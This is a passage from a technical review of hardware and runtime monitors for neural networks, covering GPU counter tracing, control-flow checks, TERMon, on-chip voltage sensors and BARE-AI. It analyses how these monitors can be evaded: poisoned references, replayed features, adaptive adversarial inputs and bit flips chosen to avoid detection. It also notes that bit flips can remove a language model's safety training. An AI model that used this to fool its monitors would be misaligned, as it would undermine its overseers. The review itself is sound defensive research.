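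The validator adds up the counts from all active SMs. Once the last SM has reported for a window, the validator compares the eight totals with the reference. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it signals the GPU's dispatcher to stop the kernel and alerts the CPU through the driver. The dispatcher also signals the validator when a kernel starts, so the application no longer needs markers around each kernel.

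Using totals should reduce false alarms, because it no longer matters which SM handles which piece of work. But totals could also hide an attack that adds work on one SM and removes the same amount from another. A larger weakness may be that the design keeps the reference in ordinary GPU memory, which buffer overflows and Rowhammer can both corrupt. The paper assumes nobody can tamper with counter data, but it doesn't explain how the design would protect the reference.

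All the results for ShadowScope+ come from simulation. Almusaddar and colleagues modelled a GPU based on NVIDIA's GTX 480, a 2010 graphics card with 15 SMs, and ran six programs, including AlexNet and CifarNet. The simulated monitor detected a missing layer in both networks. In the other four programs, the similarity between clean and attacked runs was below 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. The paper doesn't give the corresponding scores for pairs of clean runs, or any detection or false-positive rate for the hardware version, so the rates in the table above don't apply to ShadowScope+.

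The 4.6% overhead is the average drop in instructions completed per clock cycle on the simulated GPU. At the same clock speed, a program would take about 4.8% longer to run the same number of instructions. The drop ranged from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for the neural network CifarNet. It occurs mainly because the monitor's data competes with the program for the internal network and memory, which neural networks use heavily. The overhead for AI workloads may therefore be closer to 9% than to the average.

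Almusaddar and colleagues estimate that the circuits would increase the chip's area by 0.03% and its dynamic power, the part that depends on activity, by 0.28%. Such a monitor would have much less overhead than the stacked controller that Kurshan and colleagues propose, but only a GPU manufacturer could add it.

### Programs that change

A reference trace works best for a program that does the same thing every time. An image classifier with a fixed input size comes close, since every picture passes through the same layers. A language model is much less regular because its prompts and answers vary in length, and the number of requests a server processes together can change. The monitor could use the markers to choose the right reference, but somebody would have to record each reference first. With 32 batch sizes and 100 ranges of text length, a single kernel could need 3,200 references.

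Updates cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that, in the attention kernel on the H20, 50 of the GPU's SMs were doing about twice as much work as the other 28. They divided the work more evenly and made the kernel 11% faster. A check against an older reference might flag this improvement as an attack, so an operator would have to record a new reference after each such update. Each new recording gives an attacker another chance to poison it.

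*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this by checking the path a program takes through its code. It first analyses a trusted copy of the program and lists every permitted jump between blocks of instructions. While the program runs, added code records the blocks it enters, and a verifier looks for jumps that aren't on the list. A loop may run ten times or ten thousand without causing an alarm, because each repetition follows a permitted path. GPU threads run in groups of 32 that usually move in step, so one thread can keep the record for its group.

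The researchers reproduced a buffer overflow on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other edge devices. The overflow sent a program into the wrong function, and the verifier caught the illegal jump. The design also checks that the GPU program is the intended one and starts with the right settings, though in the prototype a person has to compare the records for these checks by hand.

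Eight AI models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded only entries into functions, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every block. Most of the delay comes from the software that inserts the recording code. Intel and Arm processors have hardware that can record a program's path with little delay, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no public equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs.

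WarpGuard also depends on a list of code prepared in advance. Frameworks such as PyTorch can generate GPU code while a model is running, and the list can't cover that code. ShadowScope has the same limitation, because there is no trusted recording of a newly generated kernel.

### Access to the counters

The software version of ShadowScope depends on CUPTI's Event API, which NVIDIA dropped in version 13.0 of CUDA, its GPU programming platform, according to the CUPTI *Release Notes*. A program that calls the API now receives an error. NVIDIA had previously listed it only for Volta, the V100's generation, and two older ones. The RTX 4060 belongs to a later generation, and Almusaddar and colleagues don't explain in their paper how they obtained its readings.

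The replacement gives less detail. Wang and colleagues report that since the Turing generation of 2018, NVIDIA's tools have provided only sums, averages, maximums and minimums across all SMs, whereas the V100 gave a value for each SM. They found that the software still collects the separate values before combining them, and built a tool that recovers those values. A security monitor could use the same technique, but it would depend on an undocumented data format that NVIDIA could change at any time.

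Access to performance counters is limited partly because they can leak secrets. A trace detailed enough to show that a layer is missing also shows how many layers the model has. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes attacks in which someone sharing a GPU with a model infers the order, type and size of its layers from delays and other traces left when the GPU switches between users. Almusaddar and colleagues cite earlier work that obtained similar information from performance counters. Their own markers could make such spying easier because they show where each layer begins and might also reveal the size of the input.

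By default, only administrators can use the counters, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*. NVIDIA links the restriction to its security notice about *Rendered Insecure*, a 2018 paper by Naghibijouybari and colleagues on GPU spying. An operator can still run ShadowScope with administrator rights, but this makes the monitor a more valuable target, and customers have to trust the operator with readings that could reveal the design of their models.

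Confidential computing is meant to remove the need for that trust by isolating and encrypting a customer's work so that even the machine's operator can't read it. NVIDIA offers it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The full confidential mode disables performance counters because they could reveal what the GPU is doing, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A customer who chooses this mode therefore can't use the software version of ShadowScope.

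NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent on whether this can be avoided. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode, CC-DevTools, that keeps the encryption but allows access to the counters, but the 2026.4 notes for Nsight Compute rule out profiling in "any Confidential Computing mode". Even if the development mode works, it removes the protection against spying through the counters. The GPU's attestation report also shows when this mode is on, so a cautious customer could refuse to send data to a machine that uses it.

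ShadowScope+ might avoid the conflict, because its validator could read the counters inside the GPU and send out only an alarm. Software would need the detailed readings only when recording the reference, which the owner could do beforehand with harmless test data. A cloud customer might record the reference on one GPU and run the model on another, but the paper doesn't test whether a reference works on a different card of the same type.

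## TERMon and the checking of a model's behaviour in a small circuit

Performance counters can show that a model's layers ran in the right order, but not whether the layers' outputs are plausible. Sateesan and Dushku designed TERMon, a small circuit that sits beside an image classifier and compares a short summary of each inference with the model's usual behaviour.

Other defences check the stored weights directly, so they also react to harmless changes. Sateesan and Dushku had satellites and remote sensors in mind, where reloading the model after every harmless bit flip would take a lot of resources.

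### Eight features and their ranges

Two of TERMon's eight features describe the input image: the average of its pixel values and their standard deviation, which measures contrast. Three describe activations: the average in the first layer, the share of zeros in that layer, and the largest value in a later layer. The remaining three describe the output: the probability of the model's top answer, the difference between that probability and the second-highest, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible answers.

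Each feature j has a separate permitted range for each class c that the model can predict:

ℓ(c, j) = the α/2d quantile, and h(c, j) = the 1 − α/2d quantile

For each class c, TERMon sets a range for each feature using readings from clean inferences in which the model's answer was c. The limits of each range are quantiles, the values below which a given share of readings fall. With a false-positive budget α of 1% and d = 8 features, the limits are the 0.0625% and 99.9375% quantiles. TERMon trusts a new inference only if all eight features fall within the ranges for the class the model has just chosen. If the model classifies an image as a ship, for example, TERMon checks the readings against the ranges for ships.

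Sateesan and Dushku set the ranges from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With about 5,000 images per class, each limit lies near the third most extreme reading. This is little evidence for setting a limit, but TERMon flagged only 1.03% of clean inferences on 8,000 test images.

### From ranges to bit patterns

The circuit stores the ranges as patterns of bits, which it can check all at once. Suppose a monitor has one feature, measured in whole numbers, and two classes. The range is 20 to 50 for cats and 35 to 80 for dogs. The monitor needs a threshold just below each range and another at its top, which gives 19, 34, 50 and 80. It compares each reading with all four thresholds and writes a 1 for each one the reading exceeds.

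| | Above 19? | Above 34? | Above 50? | Above 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for cats | 1 | any | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern for dogs | 1 | 1 | any | 0 |
| A reading of 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reading of 60 fits the dog pattern but not the cat pattern, so the monitor flags it only if the model's answer was "cat". "Any" marks a threshold inside the permitted range, where either bit is accepted. The design is called ternary because each entry can be 0, 1 or any.

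In hardware, each pattern consists of a value V, which holds the required bits, and a mask M, which has a 1 wherever the bit matters. A reading f matches if

(f ⊕ V) ∧ M = 0

The ⊕ operation marks the positions where f and V differ, and ∧ M discards the differences that don't matter. For cats, V is 1000 and M is 1011. Comparing the reading 1110 with V gives 0110, which the mask reduces to 0010. This isn't zero, so there is no match. The real circuit has ten classes and therefore 20 thresholds per feature, or 160 bits for all eight features. It stores 5,760 bits in total.

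Because the thresholds lie exactly at the ends of the ranges, the patterns gave the same decision as ordinary numerical comparison on every inference tested. An earlier version instead placed 15 thresholds between the 6.25% and 93.75% quantiles. All of them fell inside the permitted range, so the pattern accepted every reading. Another spaced the thresholds evenly and rounded the ranges outwards to fit, and its detection rate on one badly damaged model was 2.0%, compared with 66.6% for the final design.

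### Damaged weights

The test classifier has about 600,000 weights and gets 84% of test images right. Sateesan and Dushku flipped up to 500 randomly chosen bits in its weights and tested the damaged model at six points along the way. They did this three times with weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), which gave 18 damaged models.

Eight of the 18 lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 1.0–1.1% of their inferences, about the same as for the undamaged model. The other ten lost between 49.6 and 73.7 points, and TERMon flagged 66.5–100% of their inferences, with a mean of 88.1%.

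The number of flips did not predict the harm well. In one series, ten flips reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance, while 200 flips in another had no effect. The position of the bit matters more. Flipping the last bit of an FP32 weight changes it by about one part in ten million, but flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies a typical small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A weight that large can push the biggest activation far outside its range, which makes the damage easy to detect.

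The ten harmful cases overlap because each model in a series keeps all the earlier flips. The five harmful models in one series, for example, share the same early damage. The mean of 88.1% is based on only three random series and one small network.

With 8-bit floating-point weights, 13 of 18 models were unharmed, and TERMon flagged every inference by the other five. All five contained a weight that had turned into NaN ("not a number"), which a much simpler check could also find. The paper doesn't explain why, in one series, damage present after 100 flips had disappeared after 200, although the flips were supposed to accumulate. If a single weight caused the damage, one of the next 100 flips would have had to hit that weight, a chance of about 1 in 6,000.

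Many small devices store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which can't take such extreme values. Even 500 random bit flips barely affected the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model, so the test couldn't measure detection. A deliberate attacker would choose the most damaging bits to flip, and Sateesan and Dushku left such attacks for later work.

Researchers are trying the same idea on larger models. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how cloud services run language models, describes a system called DNA that compares neuron activations with stored distributions to detect hardware faults.

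### Unfamiliar images

TERMon is much weaker when the weights are intact and the problem is in the input. It flagged 13.6% of images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that the classifier had not been trained to recognise. Sateesan and Dushku also degraded the CIFAR-10 images in 15 ways. At the highest severity, TERMon flagged 76.2% of images with altered contrast, which directly changes one of the features TERMon uses. The next highest rate was 15.3%, for fog, and the rate was below 2.3% for ten of the 15 types of degradation.

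Some ordinary photographs are hard to classify, and the model's output is uncertain for them, as it is for many house numbers. A limit loose enough to accept these photographs therefore accepts most house numbers too. Overall measures of accuracy can hide this problem. A randomly chosen house number has higher output entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph about 84% of the time, yet an entropy threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary photographs detects only 2.8% of house numbers.

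Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason to expect poor results from a classifier's own features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, and this may not include whatever makes a new kind of object different. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector using the network's internal features rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

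### Adversarial images

Sateesan and Dushku tested two standard methods for making adversarial images. FGSM changes every pixel in a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. Neither could change a pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and each fooled the classifier on more than 3,200 of 4,000 images. TERMon flagged 16.1% of the successful PGD images and 1.3% of the successful FGSM images, the latter hardly more than its false-positive rate.

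Much of the PGD result comes from using separate ranges for each class, since a version with one set of ranges for all classes caught only 4.1%. A successful attack changes the model's answer, so to avoid detection the image has to fall within the ranges for the wrong class. But even 16.1% is too low to rely on, and the attacker in this test didn't know about TERMon.

A detector with more information can do far better than TERMon against such an attacker. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, used 2,304 internal numbers from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to detect 99.97% of successful PGD attacks, with 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. However, they trained their detector on PGD attacks, and those in the test were designed to fool only the classifier.

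Detection becomes much harder when the attacker also targets the detector. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trained a second complete network to check the first one's answers. Against PGD attacks aimed at both networks, it caught about 21.5% of them on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate. Another type of attack reduced this to 1.4%. Running a second network of the same size also roughly doubles the computation, which many edge devices can't handle.

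Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that reliably catches attacks up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks half that size. The classifier would be too slow to use, but it would still be remarkable, because researchers have struggled to make classifiers robust. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. Eight simple features are therefore very unlikely to stop an attacker who knows about them.

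### Why separate ranges beat a summed score

Sateesan and Dushku compared TERMon with a detector that combines the features into one score, the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an inference lies from the average for its class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. When the weights were heavily damaged, TERMon detected 66.5% and the combined score 66.4%. TERMon detected more of the house numbers (13.6% against 4.9%) and more of the PGD images (16.1% against 2.5%).

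The main weakness of a combined score is that normal features can hide an abnormal one. Suppose the features are independent and follow bell curves, only one is abnormal, and both detectors have a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows roughly how many standard deviations from its average that feature must be to reach the threshold.

| Number of features | Combined score | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
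| 8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 232 | 7.4 | 4.1 |

When each feature has its own range, adding another feature widens the existing ranges slightly. In a combined score, each added feature also contributes random variation to the total, which makes an abnormal value in one feature harder to detect. Changing an image's contrast, for example, mostly affects one feature. A threshold on that feature alone detected 82.4% of the altered images, while the combined score of all eight features detected 27.6%.

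The same effect helps explain why extra features hardly improved the combined score. Sateesan and Dushku added the average activation of each of the network's 224 channels, for a total of 232 features, but detection of house numbers rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%. For heavy weight damage, detection was just 1.3% using only the 128 channel averages from the last convolutional layer. Most of these averages barely changed, and they masked the changes in the few that did.

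The paper concludes that the features themselves carry too little information about unfamiliar images. That may well be right, given how much the hard photographs and the house numbers overlap. But on the original eight features, separate ranges did almost three times as well as the combined score, and the paper reports no test of separate ranges on the 232 features. The figure of 5.4% therefore doesn't show how much those features could achieve.

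Choosing better features in advance is also difficult. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in a network's features, the Mahalanobis detector got better at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones, by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best directions for finding one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding others.

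### Counting repeated alarms

Because damage to the weights persists, TERMon can wait for a second flag. It raises an alarm when it has flagged at least two of the last three inferences. If each inference has an independent chance p of being flagged, the chance that a window of three meets this rule is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers exactly two flags, which can occur in three arrangements, and the second covers three flags. For the undamaged model, p is 0.0103, so P is about 0.00032. A camera system running 30 inferences a second completes 2,592,000 windows a day, because a new window ends with every inference. About 820 of them would meet the rule by chance. Some of these windows overlap and belong to the same event, so there would be about 540 separate false alarms a day, or one every 2.7 minutes.

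Sateesan and Dushku also calculated the effect of requiring four flags in six inferences. This rule gives one false alarm in 9.2 million inferences, or about one every 3.5 days, but responds slightly more slowly than the two-of-three rule. For the harmful fault with the lowest flag rate, the two-of-three rule has at least a 99% chance of raising an alarm within twelve inferences, which take 0.4 seconds, while the four-of-six rule has a 93.6% chance.

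The four-of-six rule could also detect a lasting change in the input, even though most single unfamiliar images go undetected. If a camera began to send only images like the house numbers, p would be 0.136, and the rule would raise an alarm about every 15 seconds.

All these figures depend on flags being independent, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a scene that is hard to classify may cause a flag in every frame until it changes. If the same 1.03% of frames were flagged in one-second runs, there would be about 890 runs a day, and each would set off both rules. The CIFAR-10 images are unrelated photographs, so they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge that anyone choosing a rule needs to test it on clean data in its original order.

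Repetition can also expose an attacker who sends many adversarial images. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical test that judges a batch of images together. With only ten adversarial images, the test detected the attack 81.8% of the time, even though the attacker was trying to evade it. However, its false-alarm rate was set at 5% per batch, which would produce about 13,000 false alarms a day at three batches of ten images per second.

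### The circuit and the software it depends on

Sateesan and Dushku built TERMon on a PYNQ-Z2, a small development board whose chip combines an Arm processor with programmable logic. The monitor uses 3,733 logic cells, about 7% of those available, and needs no dedicated memory blocks or multipliers. It draws an estimated 151 milliwatts, 47 of which depend on how active the circuit is. It reaches a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed.

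That figure excludes the time to compute the eight features and send them to the circuit, and the paper gives no timings for these steps. In the prototype, the Arm processor does both, computing the features in software, and also runs the classifier. Most of the features need only a running total, a count or a maximum, so a later version could compute them in hardware as the numbers arrive.

The isolation is partial for the same reason. The circuit has its own output pin, which can warn an external safety controller even if the main software ignores the alarm. But malware on the Arm processor could send features saved from an earlier, normal inference to the circuit without triggering an alarm. The paper excludes this kind of tampering from its threat model and leaves protection of the stored thresholds to future work.

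### Voltage sensors inside the chip

A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology monitors the chip's supply voltage instead, so its detectors don't need activations or confidence scores from software. When many transistors switch at once, the voltage dips and signals travel more slowly. A sensor built from the chip's own wiring measures this delay every few nanoseconds.

In *Towards Functional Safety of Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, Meyers, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2025) used these sensors to look for unfamiliar inputs. They recorded the voltage during normal inferences, reduced each recording to its minimum, its total or a series of section scores, and set thresholds. The detector can finish before the model does. For the CIFAR-10 model, it gives a result about three-quarters of the way through the inference.

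*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, gives the full results. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images detected at a 5% false-positive rate, alongside the result for the best of five methods that use the model's output.

| Model trained on | Unfamiliar images | Voltage sensors | Best output-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
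| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 32% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 22% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 50% | 29% |
| Traffic signs | House numbers (SVHN) | 41% | 33% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 87% | 48% |

The sensors also detected essentially all images of pure random noise. These results are surprisingly good for an electrical measurement, but they come from binary networks, whose weights and activations are single bits. Such networks give output-based methods less information to use. The results also can't be compared directly with TERMon's 13.6% for house numbers, because their 5% false-positive rate allows about five times as many false alarms. At 30 inferences a second, that rate would produce about 130,000 false alarms a day.

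The voltage also depends on the previous input, because the accelerator doesn't reset between inferences. Meyers and his co-authors set their thresholds using changes from one normal image to another and looked for a different reading when an unfamiliar image followed a normal one. The difference may be smaller when unfamiliar images follow one another. If so, a lasting change in the input could be harder to detect with the voltage sensors after the first unfamiliar image, although it should be the easiest kind of change for TERMon to catch.

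The group's other detector, described in *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026), detects hardware faults. It divides each voltage recording into short sections, compares each section with a learned threshold and adds up the weighted results. It then combines the scores of several inferences. In one example, the detector flags 95% of faulty inferences but also 36% of normal ones. If errors are independent, requiring nine flags in eleven inferences lowers the false-positive rate to about 0.26% per window and still catches about 98% of faults.

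With scores combined in this way, the detector found over 99% of faults and raised no false alarms in the tests. The table shows the time it needed at 30 inferences a second for each share of weights flipped. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Binary network | 1% flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.43 s | 0.57 s | 0.10 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.00 s | 0.33 s | 0.23 s |
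| Traffic signs, convolutional | not detected in acceptable time | 0.37 s | 0.17 s |

At 60 inferences a second, the times halve. The missed fault in the traffic-sign model lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. There were no false alarms, but the 10,000 clean test recordings make only about 900 separate groups of eleven, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per group could easily have gone unnoticed. At 30 inferences a second, that rate would mean about 700 false alarms a day.

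These faults are also much larger than the ones used to test TERMon. In the fully connected network, 1% is more than 3,000 weights, whereas Sateesan and Dushku flipped at most 500 bits out of about 19 million. A flip in a binary network only changes a weight from +1 to −1 or back, so no single flip is likely to do severe damage. The test therefore doesn't show whether the sensors would detect a single damaging flip in an FP32 model.

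However, the voltage method can detect faults that TERMon's threat model excludes, such as a neuron whose output is stuck at 0 or 1. Meyers and colleagues trained their detector only on flipped weights, but it also detected stuck outputs, within three to five inferences in the convolutional MNIST network.

Each decision circuit uses only about 60 logic cells, but the sensors took up 2,136 in the tests with unfamiliar images. In those tests, the sensors and detector together drew 289 milliwatts, almost a third as much as the accelerator. A device with fewer sensors should need fewer cells and less power.

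The sensors also create a privacy risk. Meyers used on-chip voltage readings to reconstruct the images and sounds that a network was processing, so anyone who received the raw readings might be able to recover a user's private data. This is a strong reason to evaluate the readings on the chip and send out only the alarm.

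## BARE-AI and the detection of altered model weights

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on randomly chosen bit flips. An attacker who knows the model can choose which bits to flip and needs very few flips to damage it. BARE-AI is a monitor for AI accelerators that tries to detect this kind of tampering from a model's activations, find the damaged layers and repair them.

### Why a few bits are enough

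*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), the best-known example, reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in its weights. The classifier has 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is no better than guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random barely changed its accuracy.

The attack finds its targets with the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if a weight changed slightly. The attacker, who needs a copy of the model, flips the bit that should do the most harm, recalculates the gradient and repeats. ResNet-18's weights were 8-bit integers in this test, so flipping a weight's top bit changes it by half its range.

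Floating-point weights don't require such a careful search. *GPUHammer* (2025), the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, flipped the top exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight, which multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536. This reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, from 80.3% to 0.1%. Flips in the mantissa, the part that holds a number's digits, reduced the accuracy of the five classifiers tested by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attackers couldn't aim at a particular weight, so they repeatedly moved the model's data to place different weights in a weak memory cell. Eight tries were enough to reduce the classifiers' accuracy by over 99% on average.

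Some attackers want the model to keep working. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that bypass a language model's safety training with 5 to 25 bit flips. Checking for a drop in accuracy might not expose such an attack.

### Statistics from every layer

*BARE-AI* adds counters to the accelerator to compute summary statistics of each layer's activations. The table shows five of these statistics for a layer with N activations aᵢ, mean μ and standard deviation σ.

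| Statistic | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ = (1/N) Σ aᵢ | Average activation |
| Sparsity | share of activations with \|aᵢ\| < ε | How many are close to zero |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | How evenly the values are spread, where pₖ is the share in range k |
| Kurtosis | (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ | Whether a few values are extreme |
| Cosine drift | 1 − cos(a, a_clean) | How far the pattern differs from a stored clean one |

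The counters also measure variance, skewness, total energy and changes in the activations' frequency spectrum. In the paper's plotted example, an attack clearly lowered sparsity but barely changed entropy, so a monitor that tracked only entropy could have missed it.

A classifier called PULSE then uses the statistics to classify the model as clean or altered. It combines the votes of three models trained in advance, two based on decision trees and one a small neural network that processes the layers in order.

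### Finding and repairing the damage

After an alarm, BARE-AI calculates an Activation Shift Index for each layer:

ASI = (1/k) Σ |(vⱼ − cⱼ) / (cⱼ + δ)|

Here vⱼ is one of k current statistics, cⱼ is its clean reference value, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a layer's sparsity falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and its mean rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the two relative changes are 0.4 and 0.5, so the index is 0.45. The monitor subtracts the layer's usual index and flags the layer if the difference is more than two standard deviations above average.

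Damage in an early layer changes the activations of every later layer, so the index may also flag undamaged layers. The paper lists the highest-scoring layers in two attacked models but doesn't report how often the flagged layers were the ones with flipped bits.

The repair looks for weights far outside the layer's normal distribution:

z = (w − μ) / σ, and if |z| > τ, reset w to μ

In this formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's clean weights. Suppose they are 0 and 0.05, and the limit τ is 4 (the paper doesn't give its value). An attack flips the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, changing it from 0.02 to about 1,311. Its z-score is now about 26,000, which exceeds τ, so the monitor resets the weight to 0. This reduces the error from about 1,311 to 0.02.

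If an attacker flips the sign of a weight of 0.15, its z-score changes from 3 to −3, so the repair doesn't change it. A limit of 2.5 would catch it, but would also reset every healthy weight more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the weights follow a bell curve, that is about 12,000 weights in a layer of a million. When a layer's mean is near zero, flipping a weight's sign doesn't make it more of an outlier, although the paper describes large weights with flipped signs as "exactly the extreme outliers" that its filter should catch.

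### Results by model and attack

The table shows accuracy before and after the repair. The last two rows come from an attack that flips the signs of large weights.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Flips | Clean | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98.3% | 10 | 83.4% | 11.2% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.8% | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
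| BERT-Large (language) | 74.0% | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 82.0% | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (language) | 84.0% | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-18, sign flips | 97.2% | 100 | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B, sign flips | 96.3% | 100 | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% |

Detection accuracy normally means the share of correct verdicts across clean and attacked runs, so it differs from the detection rate. BARE-AI scores up to about 98% for vision models and 74–95% for language models. Attacks that choose bits by gradient are easier to detect than random flips. On three vision models, it scored 95–96% on gradient attacks and 88–90% on random flips. A version of PULSE trained only on gradient attacks still scored 93.8% on random flips.

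The repair works well on vision models when the flips create extreme weights, but much less well against sign flips. It hardly helps language models. Another table gives nearly the same figures for Llama and Qwen on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative. Guessing would score about 50%, so a repaired model that scores 27% or 28% is still useless. The researchers explain that errors build up through a language model's many layers and that the layer's mean is a poor substitute for the original weight.

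One set of recovery figures is hard to believe. It lists ResNet-18 at 94.1% after recovery from an attack that left it at 29.3%, but the table above lists the repaired model at 46.9%. The 94.1% can't be ordinary accuracy, because it exceeds the model's clean accuracy of 93.1%.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers lowered detection accuracy by only one to two percentage points in matched tests. The best results for language models, 90% and 95%, also come from 8-bit models, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The recovery figures for MMLU, 12% and 15%, are lower than the accuracies after the attack, 35% and 20%. They may be gains in percentage points, but the paper doesn't label them that way.

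The researchers also tested attackers who know which statistics BARE-AI monitors and choose flips that disturb them as little as possible. Detection accuracy was 94.3% for ResNet-18 and 93.8% for ViT-B. These accuracies are high, but the paper doesn't report how much harm the attacks did, and an attacker could accept doing less damage to improve the chance of escaping detection. None of the adaptive tests used a language model, and no test in the paper covered attempts to remove a model's safety training.

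*(A)iSpy* (2026), by some of the same researchers, gives a reason for caution. It tested similar counters against a Trojan, malicious code hidden in the software that runs AI models. The detector used five statistics per layer, including sparsity, entropy and the mean, and performed "essentially at chance". BARE-AI uses more statistics, but it wasn't tested against this kind of Trojan, even though its threat model includes it.

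### False alarms and subtle flips

How well BARE-AI detects a flip depends on which part of a 32-bit floating-point weight it changes.

| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent (8 bits) | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign (1 bit) | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa (23 bits) | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Missing a mantissa flip usually matters little. The differences in false positive rate are more puzzling, because false positives occur on clean runs and shouldn't depend on which bits an attacker flips in other runs. These differences suggest that the researchers trained or adjusted the detector separately for each group of bits. In deployment, an operator wouldn't know in advance which group an attacker would target.

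The table also conflicts with another test, in which PULSE scored 91.3% on a single random bit flip. If the weights were 32-bit and every bit was equally likely to flip, 23 out of 32 flips would hit the mantissa. Even with the best figures in the table, average accuracy would then be about 81%.

In tests with up to 1,000 flips, the false-alarm rate was 3.6–3.9%. At 30 inferences a second, 3.6% would mean about 93,000 false alarms a day. The monitor could wait for repeated flags before raising an alarm, as TERMon does. Requiring six flags in eight inferences would give about one false alarm every four days and still catch 98% of attacks within the first eight inferences, assuming a 4% false-positive rate, a 92% detection rate and independent errors. As with TERMon, similar video frames would probably make the real false-alarm rate higher.

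A false alarm could do more harm here than in most monitors, because it can trigger a repair that resets healthy weights. The paper doesn't report how accurate an undamaged model remains after an unnecessary repair. It also leaves the problem of harmless input changes to future work. For example, moving a camera from a sunny street to a dark tunnel would change the activations but not the weights, and PULSE might flag this as an attack.

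### A large detector and a small circuit

The accuracy and overhead figures describe different detectors. The researchers measured accuracy by running the full three-part PULSE in software on an RTX A6000 workstation GPU, with the counters also simulated in software. They measured overhead using a much smaller neural network designed for the chip, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. If the first layer is the input, this network has 172 parameters. It is meant to imitate the full PULSE, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy, so it is unknown how much worse it would be at detection.

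The software detector may also have had information that a real device lacks. The researchers ranked loss among the most useful features. Loss normally measures how far a model's answer is from the correct one, and a device in the field doesn't have the correct answer. The paper doesn't explain how the hardware would get this figure.

For four image classifiers, the circuit adds 2.4–2.6% to energy use, 3.4–3.9% to chip area and 9–12% (10.2% on average) to inference time. The small network needs only about six clock cycles to reach a decision, so most of the delay probably comes from collecting the statistics. Limiting the monitor to 20 counters reduces the delay to 6.3%, with a detection accuracy of 93.6%.

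The area figures depend on the generous assumption that larger models run on larger accelerators. The baseline is Eyeriss, a research accelerator, scaled down to a newer manufacturing process. The monitor for VGG-16, another image classifier, takes up 0.260 square millimetres, or 3.8% of an assumed 6.78. It would take up 11.5% of the 2.26-square-millimetre chip assumed for AlexNet. An accelerator that has to run many different models would need counters for the largest of them, so its overhead could be well above 4%.

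### Who guards the monitor

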